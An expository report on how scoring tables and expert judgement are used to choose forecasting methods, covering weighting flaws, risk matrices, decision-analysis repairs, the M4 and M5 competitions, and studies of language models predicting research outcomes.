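Forecasting and detection methods often break this condition. Suppose a causal model would get a 5 for accuracy with five years of records on prices and advertising, but the firm has kept only one year. A table might rate the model 1 for data availability and still 5 for accuracy. If data availability has a weight of 0.2, the shortage lowers the model's total by at most 0.8 of a point, even though the accuracy rating doesn't apply without the data. The firm could then choose a method it cannot run properly.

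Armstrong mixes accuracy with ease of use because an accurate method is of little use if people reject it. This reasoning raises the same difficulty. If the benefit depends on both accuracy and the chance that people will use the method, it is closer to a product than a sum. In a sum, a method that nobody will use still gets full credit for being accurate.

According to the British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, two criteria are not independent if people asked to rate an option on one reply that "it depends on" the other. The guidance adds that dependent criteria will have correlated scores, but that analysts should not drop correlated criteria unless a causal link is clear.

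Correlation creates a separate problem, double counting. Suppose the firm in the worked example adds a column for ease of use, gives it the same weight of 0.2 as cheapness, and enters the same ratings because both reflect how simple a method is. After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, extrapolation and the causal model tie at 3.67. A third column of this kind, such as speed of set-up, puts extrapolation ahead by 3.71 to 3.57. The firm has then raised the weight on simplicity from 0.2 to 0.43 without deciding to. But if it values cheapness and ease of use for separate reasons, it is right to count both.

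Methods can overlap, just as properties can. Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that picking projects from the top of a priority list is inconsistent with choosing the best set when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Similarly, a firm that wants to average two forecasts should not simply pick the two methods with the highest totals. Exponential smoothing and the moving average had the highest totals in Weber's table, but both average past values and are likely to miss the same turning points.

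### Lessons from risk matrices

Much of the formal criticism of ordinal scoring concerns risk matrices, which are in effect scoring tables with two properties, a hazard's frequency and its severity. The user rates both, and the matrix assigns each pair of ratings a level such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly selected pairs of hazards. One cause is range compression, where very different quantities receive the same rating.

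Cox also showed that a matrix can rank hazards worse than chance when the frequent ones tend to be mild. In his example, frequency and severity always add up to the same number, say 0.75, on scales from 0 to 1 where anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has one high rating, so it counts as medium, but its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 has two low ratings, so it counts as low, but its risk is 0.14. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

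This matters for method tables because, as McClelland argued, the properties of the methods still under consideration are negatively correlated too. The problem remains when ratings are added instead of multiplied. Suppose two properties each range from 0 to 1, and each range is divided into five equal parts rated 1 to 5. A method with true values of 0.39 and 0.59 is rated 2 and 3, for a total of 5. A method with 0.41 on both is rated 3 and 3, for a total of 6, although its true values add up to 0.82 and the first method's add up to 0.98.

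Such reversals may be less common in practice than in theory. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, which makes the reversals Cox described more likely. Risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones. They found a reversal only after adding artificial data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They recommend continuing to use matrices to inform decisions, but not as the sole basis for them.

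Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) studied 30 oil and gas papers that promoted risk matrices. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in a petroleum engineering magazine, gives an example in which losses of $20 million and $50 billion receive the same score. Five of the 30 papers used low numbers for the worst risks and the rest used high numbers, a choice that can change the ranking. On five-point scales where high numbers are worse, a risk rated 3 and 3 has a product of 9 and one rated 1 and 5 has a product of 5, so the first looks worse. Reversing both scales leaves the products unchanged, but lower numbers now mean greater risk, so the second looks worse.

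A weighted sum avoids this fault, because reversing a five-point scale turns every total *T* into 6 − *T*. But it still depends on where the category boundaries are set. Thomas and his colleagues found that moving the boundaries slightly could greatly change the ranking, except when higher scores stood for worse consequences.

*Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (Hubbard and Evans, 2010) extended the criticism to all the common scoring methods based on judgement. Hubbard had already made a similar argument in a book, summarised in Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). People interpret labels such as "high" differently, even when they have guidelines. Hubbard also found that 75% of answers on five-point scales are 3 or 4, so a five-level scale works almost like a two-level one, and moving one answer by one step can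 change the ranking.

He called such methods "borderline or worthless" and thought they might lead to far worse decisions than unaided judgement. He gave no credit for structure alone, and wrote in reply to the summary that many scoring methods are "every bit as formal and structured as, say, astrology". He exempted models like Dawes's, because their predictors are observations and researchers checked the predictions against reality. His objections show that scoring adds errors of its own, but only a direct comparison could show whether these outweigh the errors of unaided judgement.

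There are fewer direct experiments on risk matrices than theoretical objections to them. Thomas and his colleagues found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. The Winton Centre at Cambridge University designed a matrix whose cells grow as the risk increases. It reports that this helped people compare risks, but they still answered only 11 of 18 questions correctly.

### Repairs from decision analysis

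*The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis in petroleum engineering, concludes that the faults are inherent in the matrix and recommends decision analysis instead. Decision analysts accept weighted sums but require more from the people who supply the numbers.

The first step is to anchor the scales by tying each rating to something observable. A 5 for accuracy might mean a median error below 5%, and a 4 an error between 5% and 10%. Anchors reduce disagreement about labels and let other people check a rating. They do not make the steps equally valuable, so somebody still has to judge how much each step is worth. Under the British guidance, the best option on each criterion gets 100 and the worst gets 0. People then judge where the others fall, so an option they place halfway between the two gets 50.

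Scales of this kind need swing weights, which reflect how much the difference between the best and worst options matters. In the guidance's example, safety is very important to someone buying a family car, but it should have little weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe.

The worked example shows what can go wrong without swing weights. The firm converts its ratings to scales from 0 to 100 but keeps the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It then adds a fourth method, rated 3 for accuracy, 3 for response to change and 1 for cheapness:

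| Methods compared | Weights | Extrapolation | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 70 | 63 |
| With the fourth | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 70 | 77 |
| Original three | Swing weights: 0.58, 0.35, 0.08 | 65 | 73 |
| With the fourth | Swing weights: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 70 | 77 |

With the old weights, adding an expensive method that finishes well behind both leaders reverses their order, which is called a rank reversal. It happens because the original three methods differ by only one point on cheapness, and stretching that point to 100 exaggerates the difference. To find the swing weights, the firm multiplies each original weight by the range of ratings on that property, then rescales the products to add up to 1. For the original three methods, the ranges are 3, 3 and 1, so the products are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Adding the fourth method widens the range on cheapness to 3, which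 raises the weight on cheapness. With these weights, the causal model leads with or without the fourth method.

Swing weights do not help when strength on one property cannot make up for weakness on another, and an explicit condition is then better than a low rating. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) suggests setting absolute minimums and eliminating the options that fail them before the analysis. A firm with one year of records would then exclude a model that needs five, however well it rates on everything else. The drawback is that a sharp cut-off might exclude a useful method because the firm is a month short of data.

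A selection system can consist entirely of such conditions. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (Wątróbski, Jankowski and colleagues, 2018) gives rules for choosing among 56 methods of decision analysis according to features of the problem, such as whether the data are uncertain. The rules' recommendations agreed with the methods that experts had used in published cases. This comparison tests whether the rules reproduce expert practice, but not whether the experts chose well.

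Finally, analysts can report the range of weights for which a method remains the top choice. If the firm in the worked example can say only that the weight for response to change should be between 0.2 and 0.4, it can reject the expert panel but not choose between the other two methods. It could then test both on its own past data.

### The crayfish case

A Swedish study shows how these repairs work together on ratings from 1 to 4. In November 2012, people found marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning, in Swedish waters. They removed twelve, but nobody knew whether others had survived the cold winter. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, later analysed six possible responses. Edsman, who had over 30 years' experience of managing crayfish, rated the effects of each one on the assumption that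 it succeeded, with 4 always the best rating:

| Response | Harm to other species | Duration of harm | Feasibility | Cost | Chance of eradication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing but inform the public | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Remove by fishing | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5–25% |
| Drain and remove by hand | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30–50% |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 40–70% |
| Drain and use a biocide | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
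| Drain and raise the pH | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 70–80% |

The study defined what every rating meant. For example, a cost rating of 4 meant less than 50,000 kronor, and a 1 meant more than 500,000. It also lowered both ecological ratings to 1 if the attempt failed and the crayfish survived.

Edsman compared sure outcomes with gambles, which gave a range for each weight instead of an exact value. His answers implied that losing one level on harm to other species was as bad as a 35% to 60% chance of losing two levels on feasibility. The weight on harm therefore had to be between 0.7 and 1.2 times the weight on feasibility. Similar comparisons gave weights of 0.25 to 0.39 for harm, 0.26 to 0.36 for the duration of harm, 0.30 to 0.39 for feasibility and 0.01 to 0.04 for cost.

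The researchers calculated the lowest and highest expected score for each response. They let the initial probability that crayfish were present range from 10% to 90%, and the chance of detecting them by trial fishing from 10% to 50%, then updated the probability of presence because trial fishing had caught none. They rejected any response whose highest score was below another's lowest, which eliminated the biocide and the higher pH. Repeating the comparison separately at each combination of the extreme probabilities also eliminated dredging. Of the three remaining responses, fishing had the best worst-case score.

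The managers had done nothing, and nobody had seen another marmorkrebs in Sweden by the time of the study. This is weak evidence about the quality of the analysis, because the winter may already have killed the crayfish.

Imprecise weights made the result depend less on false precision, but they did not test whether adding the ratings was reasonable. Suppose the crayfish were certainly present. Doing nothing would then rate 1, 1, 4 and 4, and the biocide, which was certain to work, would rate 2, 2, 1 and 2. Doing nothing still scores higher under every set of weights that Edsman's answers allowed. With weights of 0.37, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.01, one of the extreme sets in the study, it scores 1.96 and the biocide 1.69. This happens because doing nothing keeps full credit for being easy and cheap even when it fails. That may be a fair view of a controversial poison, but a manager who valued ease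 only in a method that worked would need a different formula. Sahlin and her colleagues acknowledge that adding the ratings limits the preferences the formula can express, and say they chose this form for simplicity.

The researchers also treated the ratings as values, which assumes that each step from 1 to 4 adds the same amount. They did not include uncertainty about the ratings, although they say they could have.

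Errors in the ratings can matter more than errors in the weights, as an inconsistency in the British guidance shows. In its example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Changing the weights from 25, 50, 10 and 15% to 20, 60, 10 and 10% puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. But the guidance first lists C's score on one criterion as 40 and then uses 80 in the calculations, and varying the weights cannot show which score is right. With a score of 40, C would total 68.5 under the first weights and 75 under the second, so A would win both times.

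## What experts believe about method performance, and whether their predictions come true

The ratings in a table are only as good as the experts' knowledge of how methods perform. The stronger test of that knowledge is to compare experts' recorded predictions with the results. Surveys show whether experts agree, which is a weaker test because a whole panel can share a mistake. Surveys can still reveal errors, since if two experts give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong.

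### What forecasters agree on

Collopy and Armstrong (1992), in *Rule-Based Forecasting*, describe a survey of 49 practitioners and academics about what affects the accuracy of extrapolation. Of these experts, 32% agreed that simpler models forecast very random series more accurately than sophisticated ones do, 24% disagreed and 44% had no opinion. They were also undecided about whether combining forecasts suits short or long horizons better.

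A firm building a scoring table has to answer these questions. The answer to the first determines whether noise in a series should raise or lower a simple method's rating. If the firm averaged this panel's ratings, simple and sophisticated methods would probably get similar scores for noisy data, and the average would not show that nearly half the panel had no view.

The experts had clearer views about which features of a series to look at. They considered an abrupt change as important as a trend, and thought both short-term and long-term trends should affect the choice of method. These views help an author choose which features to include in a table, but not what scores to enter. Five leading forecasters, including Armstrong, gave more definite advice when Collopy interviewed them for a set of rules. For example, they recommended relying mainly on exponential smoothing for stable series.

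Sometimes the ratings depend on which profession the firm asks. In 1987 Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre asked three groups how to forecast the actions of competitors. The practitioners reported what they used and the experts what they preferred, as Armstrong shows in his review:

| Method | Practitioners (59) | Marketing experts (15) | Forecasting experts (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of people who know the situation | 85% | 100% | 83% |
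| Extrapolation from similar situations | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| Asking competitors what they intend | 22% | 60% | 33% |
| Trying the strategy on a small scale | 17% | 60% | 22% |
| Game theory | 8% | 47% | 22% |
| Role-playing | 7% | 20% | 61% |

If a firm used these percentages as ratings, role-playing would rank last of the six methods with a panel of marketing experts and second with a panel of forecasting experts. But the groups were small. Three marketing experts and 11 forecasting experts supported role-playing. If the two professions held the same views, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The gap over game theory, 7 people against 4, could easily be chance. The survey recorded preferences and didn't test the methods, so it doesn't show which profession was right.

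Experts agree much more about which criteria matter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yokum and Armstrong (1995) found an average correlation of 0.90 between the importance ratings of the four groups in their survey. The lowest correlation, between researchers and decision makers, was 0.81. Researchers rated theoretical relevance 4.81 out of 7 and decision makers rated it 3.72, but every group put accuracy first. This agreement is about weights, and two people who both consider accuracy the most important criterion can still disagree about which method is accurate.

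Even the weights experts give to criteria shift with the situation and the wording. In a second study, Yokum and Armstrong asked 27 people at a forecasting conference to rate seven criteria in eight situations. When the situation called for many forecasts, respondents rated another criterion at least as high as accuracy 46% of the time, compared with 35% when it called for few. In the first study, "timeliness in providing forecasts" ranked second to accuracy. Yokum and Armstrong thought this phrase was vague and changed it to "quickly provides forecasts", which came last of the seven with a rating of 4.12. Different people answered, but the other six criteria kept roughly the same order, so the wording probably explains most of the drop.

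Yokum and Armstrong also looked at 16 papers comparing techniques that were published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 1992. Only one used any criterion besides accuracy. A table's author can therefore find a good deal of evidence for the accuracy ratings but very little for the ratings of ease of use or interpretation.

### The belief in simple methods

Forecasters had unusually good evidence on whether complex methods were more accurate than simple ones. It came from contests on real data, where the organisers withhold the last part of each series and score the forecasts against it. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, trace the history back to a 1979 study by Makridakis and Hibon. That study found that Naive 2, which repeats the last value after a seasonal adjustment, was 1.4% more accurate than Box-Jenkins models, which academic statisticians favoured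 most at the time. Single exponential smoothing was 2.61% more accurate than Box-Jenkins.

The finding was unwelcome, but the first two M competitions, published in 1982 and 1993, produced similar results. In the third, published in 2000, Theta, another simple method, led. It beat Naive 2 by 2.46%, single exponential smoothing by 1.31% and Box-Jenkins by 1%. In 2001 Armstrong recommended simple methods because they are cheaper, easier to understand and seldom less accurate. A high accuracy rating for simple methods that year would have been better supported by evidence than almost any other rating in the table.

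The fourth competition, M4, broke the pattern in 2018. Its winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network by Slawek Smyl of Uber, had 9.4% less error than Comb, a simple combination of standard methods. Sixteen methods beat Comb, by an average of 4.49%. A firm that chose Comb because of the old belief would have had about 10% more error than the winner.

The M3 figures above are differences in percentage points. Theta's average error was 13.0% and Naive 2's was 15.5%, so Naive 2 had 19% more error than Theta. It also had 19% more error than Smyl's method in M4, so the winner's lead was no larger than before. The difference in M4 was that the leading method was complex. The choice between simple methods had already mattered before then, so a table with a single rating for "simple methods" would have been misleading even while the belief held.

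Makridakis and Petropoulos attribute the change to a new generation of full-time forecasters, advances in machine learning, and faster computers. One contestant ran five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) give another reason in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*: the top two methods in M4 both learned from many series at once. The usual approach had been to fit a separate model to each series.

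This fits the sample-size argument for why equal weights can beat regression. A complex model has many parameters to estimate, and a single series of monthly sales provides few observations. M4 had 100,000 series, so a model that learned from all of them had far more data. The old belief may therefore have been correct for models fitted to one series at a time, a condition nobody had stated because nearly everyone worked that way. A rating in a table usually omits such conditions, as well as the date of the evidence.

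Michael Gilliland, a commentator on M4, concluded that it was time to discard the belief. Whether a firm should discard it depends on which methods it can build. M4's best complex methods beat the simple ones, but standard machine-learning methods used without adaptation did poorly. In the fifth competition, M5, pure machine-learning methods won, yet only 7.5% of teams beat an exponential smoothing benchmark. Some of the other teams may have lost interest after one entry, but the low share is still a reason for a firm without specialists to start with a simple default.

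In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues accept that complex methods won M5 but argue that this will not happen again. Contests outside the M series give some reason to doubt their prediction. Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six contests on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and found that neural networks or boosted decision trees (a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees) had won the last four before M5.

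### Predictions recorded before the results

Most beliefs about methods are hard to check because nobody wrote them down before seeing the evidence. The M4 organisers, however, registered ten predictions about the contest's results two and a half months before it ended. In *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), they judged at least six entirely correct, two partly correct and one wrong, and said one needed more information.

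The count behind this apparently good record treats every prediction as equally useful, but to a firm choosing a method, a prediction matters only in proportion to the regret it prevents or causes. Bojer and Meldgaard say the results disconfirmed the first prediction, that simple methods would perform close to the most accurate ones. A firm that chose its method on that basis would have missed the 9.4% improvement. The organisers also correctly expected standard machine-learning methods to do poorly, and following that prediction would have kept a firm from a bad choice.

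The count also has no baseline. Someone who expected M4 to repeat M3 would have predicted that combinations would do well and that simple methods would stay near the top. The first prediction would have been correct, since 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, according to the organisers' 2018 report, *The M4 Competition*. The second would have been wrong, and the organisers made the same mistake. To show that their expertise improved their predictions, the organisers would have needed to be right where this expectation was wrong.

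Forecasting methods usually give ranges that are too narrow, but the top two methods in M4 estimated the uncertainty of their forecasts very precisely. Makridakis and Petropoulos knew of no earlier methods that had done so. An author who had rated every method low on this property, based on decades of experience, would have been wrong about the two best methods.

The M5 organisers submitted ten more predictions to a journal editor five days before the contest launched in March 2020. Contestants had to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart unit sales, from single products in single stores up to national totals, and were given data on past sales, prices, promotions and special events. In *The M5 Accuracy competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report that most of their predictions about the accuracy of single-number forecasts were correct.

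Their full assessment, *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2021), confirms the value of combining forecasts, using explanatory variables, and allowing for seasons and special days. It also finds great potential in machine learning and in learning across series. But simple statistical methods fitted to one series could still be competitive on the most detailed data and in estimating extreme outcomes. The best method for a national total may therefore not be the best for one product in one shop.

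Bojer and Meldgaard made nine predictions of their own about M5, based on the six Kaggle contests. Their manuscript carries the date 16 June 2020, two weeks before M5 closed, so they wrote without knowing the final results, though contestants could already see provisional scores. Four of the nine could have changed a firm's choice of method or of the data to give it. The organisers' assessment bears on all four:

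| Prediction | Result in M5 |
|---|---|
| The winner will learn across series, and models that do so will dominate those fitted to one series | Learning across series did well, but simple models of one series could compete on the most detailed data |
| Boosted trees and neural networks will beat standard methods on both accuracy and uncertainty | Machine learning did well, but simple methods could compete in estimating extreme outcomes |
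| Combinations of methods will take the top places | Combining remained critical to performance |
| Prices, promotions, holidays and other events known in advance will improve accuracy | Explanatory variables and special days remained critical |

The other five predictions would have been less useful to a firm choosing a method. One described the statistical character of the sales data, and another concerned how much product and store information would widen the lead of models that learn across series. The remaining three were about how contestants would work, for example that they would test their models on withheld data. The prediction that they would "develop innovative strategies" for the hierarchy of products and stores was so vague that almost any result would have confirmed it.

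The four useful predictions were mostly right, probably because Bojer and Meldgaard had seen nearly the same task before. One of the Kaggle contests had involved forecasting daily sales of individual products in the stores of Corporación Favorita, a grocery chain, with information on promotions and holidays. Combinations had won all six contests, and every winner had learned across series.

The experts were less able to say how much accuracy a firm would lose by ignoring their advice. In the Kaggle contests, repeating the value from the previous season gave 35% to 290% more error than the winning method. But the Kalman filter, a better traditional method, came within 2.4% of the winner's error in predicting visits to 821 restaurants, and a solution that used Kalman filters for part of the task came within about 6% in predicting visits to Wikipedia pages. A firm could reasonably accept 2.4%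 more error to use a method that its staff understand.

Bojer and Meldgaard thought machine learning was best for detailed series with many zeros and useful outside information, because the last four contests had such data and the first two, which other methods won, did not. But machine learning methods had also matured by the last four contests. XGBoost, the first successful program for boosted trees, came out only after the first contest, and nobody had yet adapted it to time series by the second. Because the data and the methods changed together, we can't separate their effects using these six contests. Someone who gave machine learning a high rating under "many zeros" in a scoring table would be relying on one of two plausible explanations.

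### Predicting which AI method will score higher

AI research allows a larger test of the same skill, because its papers report thousands of comparisons between methods on standard tests called benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), people and AI systems read descriptions of two methods with the same goal and predicted which would win on more benchmarks. Each pair of methods came from the same paper, so their test conditions were comparable. Wen and colleagues left out ties and pairs with results on fewer than three benchmarks.

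Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), who had written an average of 18.6 papers each. Five of them judged each of 45 pairs in their own area, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Using only the best expert in each area raised accuracy to 60%, but the team chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so this figure overstates what a firm could get by picking good experts in advance.

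The AI system was right on 64.4% of the pairs, seven more pairs than the experts. It combined a search for related papers with the language model GPT-4.1, which Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further) on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results. The sample was small, so the data are compatible with true accuracies of about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system. The evidence for the system is much stronger on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where it scored 77%.

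Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers of conference papers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people voting by coin toss would side with it 69% of the time. The experts' rate was only about six percentage points higher than that.

A newer study found a similar gain from past results. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, and compared it with GPT-5, a much larger model that they had not fine-tuned. The two studies produced these results:

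| Test | Pairs | Model without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, all fields | 1,585 | 51.9% (GPT-4.1) | 77.0% |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 33 | – | 63.6% |
| Mule and colleagues, language tasks | 869 | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% |
| Mule and colleagues, other fields | 705 | 46.0% (GPT-5) | 45.7% |

Both studies showed each pair to the model twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right method both times. A model that guessed at random each time would be right both times on about 25% of pairs, but Wen and colleagues describe models that scored near 50% as no better than random guessing. A model that gave consistent answers on 80% of pairs and scored 52%, for example, would be right on 65% of its consistent answers, which is well above chance. The human experts answered only once, so the scoring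 was stricter for the models.

Fine-tuning helped less in unfamiliar fields. The small model's score fell from 77.1% on language tasks to 45.7% on problems such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, slightly below GPT-5. Part of the drop may come from harder questions, because only the language test left out pairs with very similar scores. But Mule and colleagues' best version also scored only 67.5% on Wen's independently collected pairs. Weights fitted to past results also often work less well in unfamiliar fields.

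A fine-tuned model might also have learned a shortcut, such as always choosing the newer method, since researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to an old one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer method had won or lost. They then used a language model to suggest further shortcuts. Across 289 of these, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs when the shortcut favored the winner and 68.5% when it favored the loser. The system therefore relied on such features somewhat, but often chose correctly even when they favored the wrong method.

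The second study gave stronger evidence that fine-tuned models had learned shortcuts. Most of Mule and colleagues' models favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs. One version's justifications for its choices included that a method was "more recent", even when the descriptions gave no dates.

The hardest test of Wen and colleagues' system used unpublished ideas, which researchers in an earlier study had spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out. The system predicted whether each idea would beat a baseline and was right on 21 of 33. That result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out an accuracy of 50%.

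Later studies compared models with simple rules as well as with chance. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, from November 2026, asked models which of two training runs for a language model would finish with the lower error. The obvious rule, persistence, assumes that the run ahead so far will stay ahead. It correctly ordered the pairs that differed in learning rate (how far the model adjusts at each step), so models could not improve on it there. GPT-5.6 Sol beat persistence only on pairs that differed by a change in the code, and another simple rule, always picking the run without the change, also ordered those correctly. Claude Opus 5 did better on runs that differed in how training wound down, ordering 73% to 77% of them correctly.

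Models can also predict the score itself. *TasteVal* (2026) gave them the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments and asked for the score of the next one. The baseline was to repeat the last score, and random variation between identical runs limited the best possible result. Models had closed half the gap between the baseline and the best possible result. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030, though this date comes from extending a fitted curve almost four years.

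Someone can predict outcomes fairly well and still choose poorly. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models read seven papers, propose small follow-up experiments, forecast whether each would succeed, and rank them. Another AI system attempted all 415 experiments, and three model auditors judged the results. The forecasts beat a base rate, which relies only on how often such experiments succeed. The models' top-ranked choices also matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick. But Kanke could not show that these choices were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first, which is equivalent to using a default method and requires no forecasting or ranking.

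Some tests of research judgement don't measure outcomes. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Human researchers agreed with the resulting preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. This shows that the model judges proposals differently from experts. It would be a reason to trust the experts' ratings over the model's only if the proposals that experts prefer also turn out better, but on Wen and colleagues' 45 pairs, the experts' majority vote picked the better method less than half the time.

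## Controlled tests of experts' rules for choosing forecasting methods

Experts who cannot pick the better of two methods may still know useful rules about when to trust each one. Collopy and Armstrong tested such rules in 1992 with a system they called rule-based forecasting. It averages the forecasts of four extrapolation methods and weights each one by the features of the series. The system therefore resembles a scoring table whose scores change from series to series, and researchers can check its forecasts against outcomes.

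The four methods differ mainly in how they treat trend. The random walk repeats the last value and assumes no trend. Linear regression fits one straight line to the whole history. Holt's and Brown's methods, two forms of exponential smoothing, estimate the trend mostly from recent years. Setting the weights mostly means deciding how much to rely on the long-term trend, the recent trend, or the assumption of no trend.

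### From advice to numbers

Most of the rules came from Collopy's sessions with Armstrong, Christopher Chatfield, Robert Fildes, Spyros Makridakis and Steven Schnaars. When Collopy asked them directly how they chose methods, their answers were usually too vague to program. For example, one expert relied on the random walk when the data showed "high uncertainties or substantial irregularities", but didn't say how high or substantial they had to be. Collopy learned more by giving them six series to forecast and recording what they said as they worked.

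*Toward computer-aided forecasting systems* (Collopy and Armstrong, 1989) reports a pilot of this procedure with two experts and six monthly series. For a growing series with an increasingly erratic seasonal pattern, one expert put 50% of the weight on a trend method and split the rest between two no-change forecasts. His average error over the six series was 16.5%. The other expert's was 16.7%, although he finished only five series and the researchers assumed an average error for the sixth. An equal-weights combination had an average error of 16.3%, and a straight line 12.0%. The experts' choices showed no advantage over equal weights, but six series are too few to support a firm conclusion. Collopy and Armstrong hoped that a program would apply the experts' rules more consistently than the experts did, as Dawes's models of judges had done.

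Collopy and Armstrong still had to turn the experts' advice into numbers. In a 2001 handbook chapter written with Monica Adya, they describe an expert who wanted to reduce the trend by a "fair amount" when recent movements were irregular. They started with a reduction of 25% a year, tried 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% on 18 series, and moved towards values that lowered the error. They avoided going far from the starting value, and if the error fell when a weight moved in an unexpected direction, they removed the change and re-examined their reasoning. They also had a computer search for the best weights, which improved the fit to the calibration series but often produced rules that made no sense or did worse on new series.

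The resulting 99 rules, which use 18 features, draw on test results as well as opinion. Collopy and Armstrong made hundreds of test runs on 36 annual series from the first M competition before forecasting 18 new ones. They then added those 18 to the calibration set, revised the rules and forecast another 36, and repeated the process for a final 36. All 90 validation forecasts were out-of-sample, but they came from three versions of the rules. The competition's data had also been public for ten years, and the researchers acknowledged that their rules might suit only data of this kind.

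### General Motors, rule by rule

One series was General Motors' annual sales up to 1970. Sales fell in the last year, and before looking at later sales, Collopy and Armstrong judged from the graph that something unusual must have happened. They then learned that a strike had cost the company 20% of its annual sales.

Rule 2 converts sales to logarithms because the researchers expected sales to grow by percentages. Rule 3 adjusts the 1970 figure for the strike. Rule 4 applies when the last observation is unusual, and averages the 1970 figure with the forecast the rules would have made for that year from earlier data. Rule 4 changed the forecast substantially, and rule 3 changed it less. However, rule 4 applied to only two series in the study, so the researchers had almost no data to calibrate it with.

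Other rules then set the weights on the four estimates of trend. If the long-term trend was stable and no other special feature applied, the weights would have changed as follows:

| Step | Random walk | Regression | Holt | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (rule 39) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Last observation unusual (rule 48) | 0% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Long-range model only: stable long-term trend (rule 85) | 0% | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

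Suppose, with invented figures, that regression estimates growth of 6% a year, Holt's method 2% and Brown's 1%, because the strike has depressed the recent trend. The starting weights give 2.4% growth. Rule 48 raises this to 2.9% in the short-range model, and rule 85 raises it to 3.5% in the long-range model. The first year's forecast comes entirely from the short-range model, and later years rely increasingly on the long-range one.

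The rules also shrink the long-range trend as the forecast goes further ahead. The amount depends on what the analyst knows about causal forces, meaning the direction in which outside influences push the series. For a car company whose customers are becoming richer and more numerous, the force is growth. With that coding, if regression explains 90% of the variation in past sales and the trend is upward, rule 92 shrinks the trend by 1.7% a year, which leaves 92% of it in the sixth year. If the analyst instead codes the causal forces as unknown, a judgement that takes less than a minute, rules 89 and 92 together shrink the trend by 8.3% a year, which leaves 65%.

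### Gains over equal weights

Collopy and Armstrong measured accuracy by the median absolute percentage error (MdAPE), the middle value of the errors when each is expressed as a percentage of the actual value. Averaged over the three validation sets, the rules' MdAPE was lower than that of an equal-weights combination by 13% for forecasts one year ahead and by 42% for forecasts six years ahead. Both differences were statistically significant.

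The six-year gain appeared in all three sets, but most of the one-year gain came from the last, where the rules had an error of 3.2% against 4.3% for equal weights. In one of the other sets the rules had an error of 2.5% against 2.8%, and in the other both methods had 3.1%. Using the median error also favoured the rules. In the last set, the only one with other measures reported, the rules had a higher mean percentage error than equal weights. They did better on a typical series but must have missed badly on a few, which would matter to a firm that loses most of its money in its worst years.

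The rules helped most where Collopy and Armstrong had predicted. The next table gives the median error over all six years as a fraction of the random walk's error:

| Type of series | Number | Equal weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forces known | 104 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Causal forces unknown | 22 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
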